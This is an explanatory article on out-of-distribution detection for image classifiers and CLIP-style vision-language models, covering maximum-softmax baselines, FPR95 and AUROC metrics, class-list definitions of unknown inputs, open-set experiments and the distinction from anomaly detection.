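# Baselines and benchmarks for open-vocabulary out-of-distribution detection

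## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is it scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier can choose from. An image of a listed class is in-distribution (ID), and an image of anything else is OOD. A classifier alone would give an OOD image a wrong label, but a system with a detector can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of autonomous driving, where the system should alert the driver and hand over control when it encounters objects absent from its training data.

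A bare classifier cannot do this because of the way it arrives at an answer. A neural network for $K$ classes computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier returns the class with the largest $p_k$. The probabilities of the listed classes sum to 1, so none is left for "something else". If a network trained to tell cats from dogs is given a picture of an aeroplane, it will still divide 100% of the probability between cat and dog, and it may assign much more to one than the other.

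Failing to detect out-of-distribution images can harm patients in skin-cancer screening. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analysed a 2019 competition in which 64 teams trained algorithms on 25,331 close-up images of eight skin conditions. The test images also included other conditions, such as scars, eczema and psoriasis, which the organisers had told the teams to expect and to put in a ninth category. On average, the 25 best algorithms put only 11% of these images in that category, about what random guessing among nine categories would give. They labelled 47.1% of them as cancers, most often basal cell carcinoma, probably because that cancer is pink and so are most of the unlisted conditions. A clinic that followed these labels would have ordered many needless biopsies. In a comparison with 18 dermatologists,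 the algorithms did better on most of the listed conditions, but on the unlisted ones the dermatologists were right 26% of the time and the algorithms 6%.

Adding more classes would help only to a limited extent, because some classes have far too few examples to train on. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used data in which 26 common skin conditions made up about 80% of cases. Hundreds of rarer conditions made up the other 20%, and some had only one recorded case.

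### The maximum-softmax baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed rejecting an input $x$ when its largest softmax probability, $S(x) = \max_k p_k$, falls below a threshold $\lambda$. This simple method needs no retraining and no out-of-distribution examples, because it uses only probabilities that the classifier already computes. Later papers call it maximum softmax probability (MSP) and usually date it to 2017, when Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper appeared at a conference.

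Suppose a three-class network produces the logits 5, 2 and 1 for one image and 2, 1 and 0.5 for another. The largest probability is 94% for the first image and 63% for the second. If $\lambda$ is 80%, the detector accepts the first image and rejects the second.

The method assumes that a trained network is less confident on unfamiliar inputs, but Hendrycks and Gimpel gave a reason to doubt this. The exponential function grows so fast that small additions to a logit can change the probabilities a great deal, and networks seldom spread probability evenly for any input. In their experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, which is far too high to be a sensible measure of confidence. But real digits tended to score even higher, and a detector only needs familiar inputs to rank above unfamiliar ones.

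### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure here because if one image in a hundred is OOD, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore measure the two kinds of error separately, which requires choosing which class to call "positive". If ID is the positive class, a true positive is an ID image that the detector accepts, and a false positive is an OOD image that it accepts.

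For example, suppose a test has 20 ID images and 10 OOD images. A threshold set to pass 19 of the ID images also passes 3 of the OOD images.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true positive rate | accepted ID images ÷ all ID images | 19/20 = 95% |
| False positive rate | accepted OOD images ÷ all OOD images | 3/10 = 30% |
| Precision | accepted ID images ÷ all accepted images | 19/22 = 86% |

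FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where recall is 95%, so in this example it is 30%. Lower is better. For a user who can tolerate losing one known image in twenty, FPR95 is the share of unknown images that the detector will wrongly accept.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly drawn ID image scores higher than a randomly drawn OOD image. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

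FPR95 and AUROC can give rather different impressions of the same detector. The example contains 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of an ID and an OOD image. The ID image certainly scores higher in 133 of them (19 accepted ID images × 7 rejected OOD images) and certainly scores lower in 3. The threshold doesn't determine the order within the other 64 pairs, so an FPR95 of 30% is compatible here with any AUROC from 66.5% to 98.5%. This is a good reason to report both metrics.

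Unlike AUROC and FPR95, precision depends on how common OOD images are. If the same detector, at the same threshold, receives 1,000 OOD images along with the 20 ID ones, its 30% false positive rate lets 300 of them through, and precision drops from 86% to 6%. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) next to AUROC for this reason. A benchmark with equal numbers of ID and OOD images is a poor guide to precision when one kind is rare.

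The choice of positive class also varies between papers. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) counts ID images as positive, while *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts OOD images as positive. AUROC is the same either way, because reversing both the labels and the scores doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly. Precision and FPR95 do change. When OOD images are positive, FPR95 is the share of ID images that a detector wrongly flags as OOD when it catches 95% of the OOD images. FPR95 figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same convention.

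### Why the baseline lasted

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their score on images, text and speech. A selection of their results shows how widely it worked and where it failed. The last column gives the average top probability the network assigned to the OOD inputs.

| Trained on (ID) | Tested against (OOD) | AUROC | Average top probability on OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
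| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| Handwritten digits | random noise | 90% | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | letters in printed typefaces | 85% | 92% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 75% | 65% |
| Newspaper text (part-of-speech tagging) | weblog text | 61% | 93% |

The last two columns are only loosely related, because a high probability on an unknown input hurts detection only if the known inputs do not score higher. The digit network gave noise a top probability of 91%, yet noise was still fairly easy to separate from digits. Weblog text received 93% and was nearly inseparable from newspaper text, which it closely resembles in style.

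Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). The survey adds that earlier work on deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary data, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel used one existing public dataset as the unknown data for a classifier trained on another. Anyone with a trained classifier could quickly repeat the test. Hendrycks and Gimpel asked later researchers to run the softmax detector on their own classifiers and compare against those results instead of copying numbers from the paper.

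They had already shown that a second method could beat the baseline. It added a network component that learned to reconstruct the input and to tell clean examples from distorted ones. This raised the average AUROC from 93% to 100% on handwritten digits and from 80% to 97% on speech. The second method needed extra training and artificially distorted examples, and the plain score became widely used instead.

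Nine years later, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that simple scores of this kind still tend to match the state of the art, even on harder benchmarks. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, compares every other method with this score. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) include it in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, which compares detectors for image–text models and uses FPR95 as the main measure.

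*VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibrated deep learning, calls maximum softmax probability the simplest and most widely used baseline. It also cites a 2019 finding that this score performs poorly on large, difficult sets of classes, where the largest raw logit, before any softmax, did consistently better.

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach because the softmax only compares the listed classes with one another, and doubt about which of them an image belongs to differs from doubt about whether it belongs to any. A blurred animal that might be a cat or a dog gets a low score although it is ID, while an aeroplane gets a high one if it shares the features the network uses to tell cats from dogs. Using the features from which the network computes the logits doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The training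 had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. A detector that measured how far each image's features lay from those of the training classes reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above guessing.

### Near and far unknowns, and ImageNet

The dogs in that experiment are an example of near-OOD, which means unknown classes that closely resemble the listed ones, while far-OOD classes do not resemble the listed ones. For a dermatology classifier, Guha Roy and colleagues count an unseen skin condition as near and a photograph of something other than skin as far. They describe the near task as harder and less studied.

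Near and far test sets are easy to separate when the class list is short and harder when it is long. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, so Zhang and colleagues could separate the test sets by content. They counted apples and bottles as near, because these are also objects, and printed digits and surface textures as far. With a thousand varied classes, almost anything resembles something on the list, so they sorted the test sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. "Near" then means little more than that the detectors available in 2023 performed poorly on the test set.

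The thousand classes are those of ImageNet-1k, a collection of labelled photographs used for most of the results in this field. It has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, and detector studies usually take their ID test images from the validation set. Its class names come from WordNet, a lexical database that groups English synonyms into sets called synsets and arranges them in a hierarchy from general to specific. The full ImageNet covers 21,841 synsets with 14.2 million images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). For the thousand-class version, the organisers chose synsets so that none is an ancestor of another, which means the list cannot contain both "dog" and a breed of dog.

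### How CLIP classifies

The classifiers described so far have a fixed class list, and adding a class requires new labelled images and more training. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, takes its class list as text at the time of use. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe the model in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors in the same space. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

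The encoders learned from 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Each training step compared every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the roughly one billion mismatched ones. The images had no class labels, and the only training signal was which text went with which image.

Classification reuses this matching ability:

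1. Put each class name into a sentence, called a prompt, such as "a photo of a dog".
2. Run the prompts through the text encoder, which gives one vector per class.
3. Run the image through the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity $s_k$ between the image and each class.
5. Divide the similarities by a number $\tau$, the temperature, and apply the softmax.

For an image $x$ and $K$ class names this gives

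$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

and the answer is the class with the largest $p_k$. The class vectors can be stored and reused, so a change of class list costs only a few runs of the text encoder.

The prompt matters because CLIP's training texts were mostly sentences, rarely single words. Context also helps with ambiguous names. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and "boxer" could be a dog or an athlete. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a {label}." in place of the bare name, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 prompts. Their best model reached 76.2% without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million examples. This matched the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on all of them. CLIP was much weaker on specialised images, such as satellite photos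 and tumour slides.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the softmax exaggerates differences between similarities. CLIP learned its temperature during training, starting from 0.07 with a floor of 0.01. Changing $\tau$ never changes which class comes first for a given image, but it can change which of two images gets the higher detection score. Suppose image A has similarities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10 to three class names, and image B has 0.25, 0.22 and 0.22. At a temperature of 0.01, the largest probability is 73% for A and 91% for B. At a temperature of 1, it is 35.6% for A and 34.0% for B, so the order reverses. A's close runner-up lowers its score at the low temperature, while at the high temperature the score depends mainly on how far the top similarity is above the average of the three. Ming and colleagues use a temperature of 1 in Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), their version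 of the maximum-softmax score for CLIP.

Li and colleagues' objection applies only partly to CLIP. Its training texts described far more than any one class list, which encouraged its encoders to learn what separates dogs from cats whether or not a user lists both. But CLIP must still choose a label from the user's list. In an example from Ming and colleagues, CLIP labels a picture of a tree "bird" when the list includes "bird" but not "tree". The tree is OOD for that list, regardless of how many trees were in the 400 million training images, and stops being OOD once the user adds "tree".

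## What counts as unknown when the class list can be anything?

For a conventional classifier, "absent from training" and "absent from the class list" mean the same thing, so either can define an unknown class. With a vision-language model (VLM) such as CLIP, a class can appear in the training data but not in the class list, like the tree that CLIP labels "bird".

Miyai and colleagues therefore define the task by the class names the user provides. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the class list and $y(x)$ is the class that image $x$ shows, then

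$$x \text{ is OOD} \iff y(x) \notin \mathcal{Y}$$

Whether an image counts as unknown depends on the class list, not on the pretraining data, so a detector needs the list as well as the image. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025), a later survey, also defines an image as in-distribution (ID) if its class is among the candidate categories.

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, came to the same definition from an older line of work. In 2013, Scheirer and colleagues had described the "closed-set assumption" of almost all vision models at the time, that every class met in use is already known from training. Miller and colleagues argue that the class list, which they call the query set, reintroduces this assumption after training on internet-scale data seemed to remove it, because the model can only answer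 with a name from the list.

The older definition is still in use. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) describes the task as telling whether an input comes from the same distribution as the training data, although the detectors it studies work from class names. *OODBench* (2026) rejects definitions by category because concepts in an open vocabulary have no sharp boundaries, and because the makers of most large models do not release their training data, so nobody can check which categories are new to a model. The second objection does not affect the class-list definition, which does not depend on training data, but the first does, as the hard cases below show.

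A rival definition is based on what the model can recognise. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) count a concept as OOD for a model when the similarity between the image and the concept's name does not exceed that model's threshold. They set the threshold so that, for about 95% of 2,000 background images, the highest similarity to any of 553 concept phrases falls below it. By this standard, 37 models recognised between 1.3% and 79.8% of the benchmark's 30,752 images.

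Whether a model recognises an object is separate from whether the object is on the user's list. A detector should reject an unlisted tree even though the model recognises it. If the model has never learned the name of an obscure ritual object, the detector will probably reject it by mistake even when it is on the list. Luo and colleagues measure the gap in knowledge behind this mistake, which is useful to know before choosing a model, but their measurement doesn't show whether a detector can reject the unlisted tree.

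### Hard cases for the definition

An image of a couch is ID if the class list contains "sofa", because the two words name the same kind of thing. But a softmax score treats every name as a separate class, even when two names are synonyms. At a temperature of 0.01, an image with similarities of 0.30 to "sofa" and 0.20 to "car" gets a top probability above 99.99%. If the user adds "couch" and its similarity is also 0.30, the two synonyms get about 50% each. A detector with a threshold of 80% will then reject the image, even though both names describe it correctly.

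One word can also name two classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that "maillot" appears in two ImageNet class names, one meaning tights for dancers or gymnasts and the other a woman's swimsuit. CLIP's developers wrote their own version of the ImageNet names, apparently because they knew of such problems. A class list therefore has to specify what each name means before anyone can say what is missing from it.

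Whether an image counts as unknown depends on how broad the listed names are. If "dog" is on the list, a husky is ID, because every husky is a dog. If only "husky" is on the list, a poodle is OOD, and a distant dog whose breed nobody can make out has no definite status. Real lists mix broad and narrow names. According to *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022), WordNet divides 350 of ImageNet's thousand classes into sub-classes. Test builders therefore can't make huskies unknown by deleting "husky" from a list that still contains "dog".

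An image may also show a dog beside a bicycle when only "dog" is listed. The image as a whole is ID because it shows a listed class, but an object detector, which draws a box around each object and names it, should accept the dog's box and reject the bicycle's. The definition is clear only once someone has decided whether it applies to images or to objects.

A pencil drawing of a dog is ID if "dog" is on the list. Researchers distinguish a change in what an image shows (semantic shift) from a change in how it looks (covariate shift), and only the first makes an image OOD under the class-list definition. Under a definition based on the training distribution, the drawing could be OOD for a network trained on photographs. Miyai and colleagues describe "full-spectrum" benchmarks that apply the class-list definition by counting corrupted and restyled ImageNet images as ID, which penalises detectors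 that reject them. If a user wants only photographs, a bare list of nouns doesn't express that requirement.

### Deleting the right answer

Miller and colleagues turned the definition into an experiment that needs no separate set of unknown images. They first tested each image with every class in the dataset on the list and kept the correct predictions. They then tested it again with its true class removed, so that any answer had to be wrong, and called these answers open-set errors. A good detector gives high scores to the correct predictions from the first pass and low scores to the open-set errors.

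For classification, they used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and six of the field's early models. The second pass always produces 50,000 errors because the model must choose from the 999 remaining names, all of which are wrong. The table's results use the largest softmax probability as the detection score, or the largest sigmoid output for SigLIP, which has no softmax.

| Model | Accuracy with all names listed | AUROC | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at 95% precision |
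|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (small version) | 62.1% | 79.7% | 46.2% | 3.4% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 81.0% | 48.1% | 8.3% |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 79.0% | 46.0% | 3.4% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 82.8% | 52.8% | 5.0% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 81.0% | 52.1% | 2.2% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 83.9% | 54.7% | 10.5% |

About half of the predictions the detector accepts are wrong when the threshold is set to keep 95% of the correct ones. A threshold strict enough for 95% precision keeps fewer than 12% of the correct predictions, whichever score is used. The entropy of the softmax probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, did slightly better for some models and reached 58.4% precision with LanguageBind. The raw cosine similarity of the best-matching name did worse than the softmax for every model on which Miller and colleagues compared the two.

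These precision figures depend on the mix of inputs, and here every image appears once as a known and once as an unknown. At CLIP's precision of 46.2%, its detector accepted roughly 34,000 of the 50,000 errors, an FPR95 of about 69%. If only one input in ten were unknown, the same threshold would give a precision of about 89%, but the FPR95 would still be 69%, which is poor whatever the mix.

The test is also hard by design, because it removes only the true class name from the list and keeps the most similar ones. ImageNet has many dog breeds, and the model will often confidently label a picture of a deleted breed as a similar one. The results therefore describe near-OOD detection, and they count confusing two terriers as heavily as confusing a terrier with a teapot. A few of the "errors" may be correct, since ImageNet has two classes named "maillot" and deleting one leaves the other in the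 list. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes accurate labels.

They also compared open-set errors with ordinary mistakes, where the right name was available but the model chose another. At 95% precision, CLIP's detector kept 30.0% of correct predictions when filtering out ordinary mistakes, but 3.4% when filtering out open-set errors. They attribute the difference to overconfidence on unlisted classes. But part of it arises because CLIP made fewer ordinary mistakes (18,977) than open-set errors, and precision falls when there are more errors to filter. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the number of errors, was 80.7% for ordinary mistakes and 79.7% for open-set errors.

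For object detection, Miller and colleagues used COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 labelled classes. In the second pass, they removed every class present in the image from the class list. Seven detectors produced between 112,923 and 1,485,600 errors on 4,952 images. The largest figure is exactly 300 per image, and two other detectors made exactly 100 per image, which suggests that these detectors filled a fixed quota of boxes. A wrong box does little harm if its score is low, so the counts matter less than the ranking, but the ranking was also poor. At 95% recall, precision ranged from 5.9% to 21.9%, and at 95% precision, the detectors kept between 16.3% and 48.5% of correct boxes, using the best score for each detector.

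The classifiers and the object detectors failed in different ways. Classifiers gave some errors very high scores, which made precision low even at a strict threshold. Object detectors gave many correct boxes low scores, so a threshold low enough to keep those boxes also kept many errors. Most of the object detectors already had a built-in "background" option for things outside the list, usually a vector of zeros, but it did not prevent this problem.

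Judging by the table, a better classifier was usually also a better open-set detector. This did not hold for object detectors. Of the seven, ViLD found and named listed objects most accurately but was the worst at separating correct boxes from errors.

### Would a longer list help?

If the right name is missing from the class list, an obvious remedy is to add names. Miller and colleagues first added random strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl", and counted an image as unknown if its best match was one of them. With 2,500 strings, the six classifiers' results changed as follows.

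| Model | Open-set errors, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50,000 → 35,092 | 62.1% → 57.3% |
| ALIGN | 50,000 → 37,738 | 65.2% → 61.2% |
| CoCa | 50,000 → 34,360 | 63.4% → 58.2% |
| ImageBind | 50,000 → 22,872 | 76.8% → 68.4% |
| SigLIP | 50,000 → 26,110 | 75.7% → 69.0% |
| LanguageBind | 50,000 → 21,230 | 78.5% → 69.1% |

Random strings removed more than half of ImageBind's errors, but also about 4,200 of its correct answers. The benefit depends on which errors they remove. For CLIP and ALIGN, 500 strings mostly removed low-scoring errors that a threshold would have removed anyway. For ImageBind, they also removed confident errors. Some strings worked far better than others, and "awy" was especially effective with ImageBind, for unknown reasons.

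Miller and colleagues also skipped the text encoder and added random vectors with the same mean and spread as the class vectors. With 2,500 of these, SigLIP's errors fell to 2,258, but its accuracy fell to 21.1%. CoCa hardly changed. With 100 random vectors, the object detector Detic had perfect precision at every threshold, but it kept only 371 of its 14,670 correct boxes. A method that adds names therefore has to report accuracy on the listed classes alongside its detection scores. *QueryAdapter* (2025) replaces random words with the names of objects that commonly appear in the training data, which is one of several ways to choose negative labels more carefully.

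Adding real nouns was less promising. Miller and colleagues lengthened the ImageNet list with WordNet classes that share a grandparent with an existing class but not a parent, so the new names were related to the old ones, but not closely. Over ten random draws, both classification and open-set performance declined as the list grew. They did not test a list of every noun, and concluded only that this "may not be a feasible approach".

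There are further reasons to doubt it. A dictionary contains synonyms and names at every level of generality, so a husky would match "husky", "sled dog", "dog" and "animal", and someone would still have to decide which of these belong to the user's classes. It also contains many scholarly words that rarely occur in captions. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* found that using such words from WordNet as parent names could lower CLIP's accuracy. *Unconstrained Open Vocabulary Image Classification* (2024) trained models to name an image without any class list, and their accuracy on standard benchmarks slowly fell as the training data approached a full dictionary of object nouns. Ye, Liao and colleagues (2026) also note in *TTL* that any fixed set of outside labels is finite, while the range of things that may turn up is open-ended.

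Changing the class list can also invalidate a threshold. *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary* (2026) examines models that assign a class to every pixel, with thresholds set to miss at most 10% of the relevant pixels on average. In several of these models, each label's score depends on which other labels are present, for instance through a softmax over the whole list. Adding labels therefore shifts the old scores, and the 10% guarantee can fail. The paper proposes scoring each label against a fixed bank of reference names instead of the user's current list.

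CLIP computes an image's vector without using the class names, so an added name can only compete with the other names. Some object detectors, such as Grounding DINO, instead feed the names into the network that processes the image, so a name can change what the network extracts from the image. In *The Cost of Omission*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut COCO's list from 80 names to eight and measured accuracy on those eight classes. The large Grounding DINO model lost 16.2 points of AP50, a standard accuracy measure that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one enough. When the list included "bowl" but not "vase", the model labelled a vase in one image as a bowl.

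Zhang, Wang and colleagues then added names back while still allowing the detector to report only the eight classes. Names of objects present in the image recovered 12.4 points, while the same number of absent names recovered little. Closely related names could do harm. For example, other words for trains lowered the score of a real train. Their method has CLIP propose eight names for each image, drops those related to the user's classes, and gives the rest to the detector as context. It recovered 79% of the lost accuracy for Grounding DINO and 66% for a second detector. Short lists thus reduce accuracy in such detectors by themselves, and the remedy is to add a few names that fit the image rather than a dictionary, which would consist almost entirely of absent names.

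### Can a detector ignore the names?

Instead of adding names, a detector might use none and judge only whether an image looks unfamiliar. A score that depends on the image alone cannot work for every list. Suppose it rates a random cat as more familiar than a random dog 80% of the time. Its AUROC is then 80% for a user who lists "cat" and treats dogs as unknown, but 20% for a user who lists "dog" and treats cats as unknown. The two AUROCs average 50% whatever the first one is.

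Many label-free detectors do get some information about the list, because they train on images of the listed classes without being told which is which. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that this may not save them. They call the failure label blindness. The argument runs as follows, with portraits as the example:

1. An image has two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In a portrait these might be the person's identity and their expression.
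2. The network trains on a substitute task that needs only $x_1$. It might learn to match two altered copies of the same picture, for which the person's identity is enough.
3. Training discards whatever the task does not need. The network turns the image $x$ into a representation $z$ by minimising $I(x;z) - \beta I(z;y_1)$. Here $y_1$ is the answer to the training task, $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The best $z$ then satisfies $I(x_2;z) = 0$, so it holds nothing about expression.
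4. The user's classes depend only on $x_2$. Training only on happy and sad faces restricts the expressions, but because the two parts are independent it reveals nothing about identity and gives the network no reason to keep expression.
5. It follows that $z$ contains no information about the user's classes, and any score computed from $z$ separates listed from unlisted ones no better than chance.

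The conclusion follows if the premises hold exactly, but they seldom will, because real networks keep more information than the minimum and features of real images are rarely independent. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to the approximate case with Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the error rate when a representation contains little information about the label. With seven equally common expressions and no information shared between representation and label, the bound is 6/7, the same as guessing. It falls gradually as the shared information increases.

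They also claim that any network that compresses its input must be unable to distinguish the classes in some set of labels, since one can always define classes by the information the network discards. This rules out a label-free detector that works for every list. It doesn't show that a given detector fails on lists people would actually use, which has to be tested by experiment.

Yang and colleagues' test, Adjacent OOD detection, randomly declares a quarter of the classes in a single dataset unknown, and they repeated this with three different splits. Known and unknown images then share everything except the label, and the same face may appear in both groups with different expressions. Common benchmarks draw their unknown images from another dataset, so differences in style or subject can reveal which images are unknown. The table shows average AUROC for a selection of methods.

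| Method | Faces (7 expressions) | Cars (196 models) | Food (101 dishes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, trained with labels | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| Matching altered copies, nearest-neighbour distance | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Predicting rotation, nearest-neighbour distance | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Reconstruction by a diffusion model | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIPN, softmax score | 58.7% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
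| CLIPN, "agree to differ" score | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

The three label-free methods perform close to chance almost everywhere, as the theory predicts. The labelled baseline does better but is still far from safe, with an FPR95 above 80% on all three datasets.

CLIPN is a zero-shot detector that adds a second text encoder, trained to represent the absence of a class. It does use the class names, and Yang and colleagues state that their theory does not cover such pretrained models, so its results cannot confirm the theorem, but they show a related weakness. CLIPN did well on cars and food but was near chance on faces. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its training captions, which often give the make and model of a car but attach "angry" to pictures without any face, including one of a fist. They support this explanation with examples rather than a controlled test. If it is right, supplying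 a class name helps only to the extent that the model has learned what that class looks like in the user's images.

Ignoring labels can still be reasonable when the user doesn't need to distinguish the listed classes from neighbouring ones. Yang and colleagues give the example of a system for detecting any disease, where treating a new disease like a known one does no harm. Industrial anomaly detection, which looks for defects in a known product, also deals with a narrower range of possible problems.

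### Three meanings of "open-vocabulary OOD detection"

In its broad sense, open-vocabulary OOD detection covers any detector that works with whatever class names the user supplies. It is easily confused with open-vocabulary object detection, which locates objects named in a list and draws boxes around them. Miller and colleagues point out that tests of open-vocabulary object detection add the new classes to the list, whereas OOD detection concerns classes missing from it.

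Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the term more narrowly. They train a detector on images from a tenth of the listed classes, then test it with the names of all of them. Their method, NegPrompt, learns prompts that stand for the opposite of a class and can be reused with new class names. On ImageNet, they trained it on 16 images for each of 100 of the 1,000 classes. Its average FPR95 was 25.9%, up from 23.0% when it was trained on every class. The average for LoCoOp, an earlier method that also learns prompts from ID images, rose from 28.7% to 37.1%. On four harder tests, which divide ImageNet into known and unknown classes, NegPrompt's FPR95 rose from 8.2% to 13.4%.

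Miyai and colleagues raise two objections to this setting. Because the test mixes the classes used in training with the other 90%, the average does not reveal how well the detector handles the new ones. And in other fields "open-vocabulary" usually implies that training and test classes do not overlap. They split the setting in two:

| Term | Training images | Class names at test time | Compare with |
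|---|---|---|---|
| In-class open-vocabulary OOD detection | some of the listed classes | all listed classes, including those used in training | few-shot methods |
| Zero-shot open-vocabulary OOD detection | a separate set of classes | only classes not used in training | zero-shot methods |

The experiments of Li, Pang and colleagues belong in the first row. For the second, Miyai and colleagues recommend using ImageNet's hierarchy to choose training classes that are unlike the test classes. Otherwise, a detector might train on one kind of terrier and be tested on another, so it would have seen very similar images even though it had seen none of the listed class.

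## How does rejecting unlisted classes differ from anomaly detection?

Anomaly detection looks for inputs that depart from a predefined notion of normal. With images, it is usually applied to factory inspection, where an undamaged part is normal and a faulty one is an anomaly. A scratched bottle should fail such an inspection, but an OOD detector should accept it if the class list includes "bottle", because it is still a bottle and therefore ID.

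In both tasks, the user decides what belongs, but a user of anomaly detection specifies the acceptable state of an object, while a user of OOD detection specifies a set of classes. Jeong, Zou and colleagues (2023) point out in *WinCLIP* that a hole in cloth is a defect in ordinary clothing but may be intended in distressed fashion.

### Five tasks on one grid

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compares five fields that had developed separately: anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, OOD detection and outlier detection. It divides anomaly detection into two types. Sensory anomaly detection looks for a change in appearance within the same class (covariate shift), while semantic anomaly detection looks for a new class (semantic shift) and is the same problem as novelty detection. Miyai and colleagues stress that anomaly detectors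 usually have to mark where the fault is, a difference reflected in the table's last column.

| Task | What it has to find | Normal classes | Must it classify normal inputs? | Must it locate the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | an altered state of a known class | usually one | no | usually |
| One-class novelty detection, or one-class classification | a new class | one | no | no |
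| Multi-class novelty detection | a new class | several | no | no |
| Open-set recognition | a new class | several | yes | no |
| OOD detection | a new class | usually several | yes | rarely |
| Outlier detection | anything unlike the majority | whatever the majority is | no | no |

Handwritten digits can illustrate most of these tasks. In one-class novelty detection, a detector learns from images of a single digit and has to reject the other nine. In the multi-class version, it learns from six digits and has to reject the remaining four. Open-set recognition uses the same split but also requires the detector to tell the six known digits apart. In outlier detection, the method has to find a few images of other digits mixed in with many images of one digit, without a separate training set. OOD detection conventionally treats all ten digits as known and takes its unknown images from another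 dataset, such as pictures of clothing.

Open-set recognition and OOD detection pose the same problem and differ mainly in how researchers test for it. Open-set researchers also discourage the use of extra training data because they want a theoretical bound on the risk from unknown classes. Novelty detection differs from anomaly detection partly in purpose, since people who use novelty detection often want to keep the new examples and learn from them.

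*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes one-class classification as open-set recognition with $K = 1$. The maximum-softmax score doesn't work in this case because the softmax divides a number by itself, giving every input a probability of 100%. A one-class detector has to measure similarity to the class in absolute terms or compare the class with something outside it.

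### Did CLIP merge these fields?

Miyai and colleagues argue that VLMs merged some of the fields and left others inactive. Up to June 2024, they counted 13 papers at leading venues that used VLMs for OOD detection and six for sensory anomaly detection. They found two on semantic anomaly or novelty detection, one on outlier detection and none on open-set recognition. They give a different reason for each decline:

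- **One-class novelty detection** had become too easy, with scores of around 99% on its common test sets.
- **Multi-class novelty detection** treats all the known classes as one, which wastes CLIP's ability to tell classes apart.
- **Open-set recognition** merged into OOD detection when OOD researchers began to split ImageNet into known and unknown classes, as open-set researchers had done with smaller datasets.
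- **Outlier detection** had mostly served to clean large unlabelled collections for training, and CLIP reduced the need for such collections.

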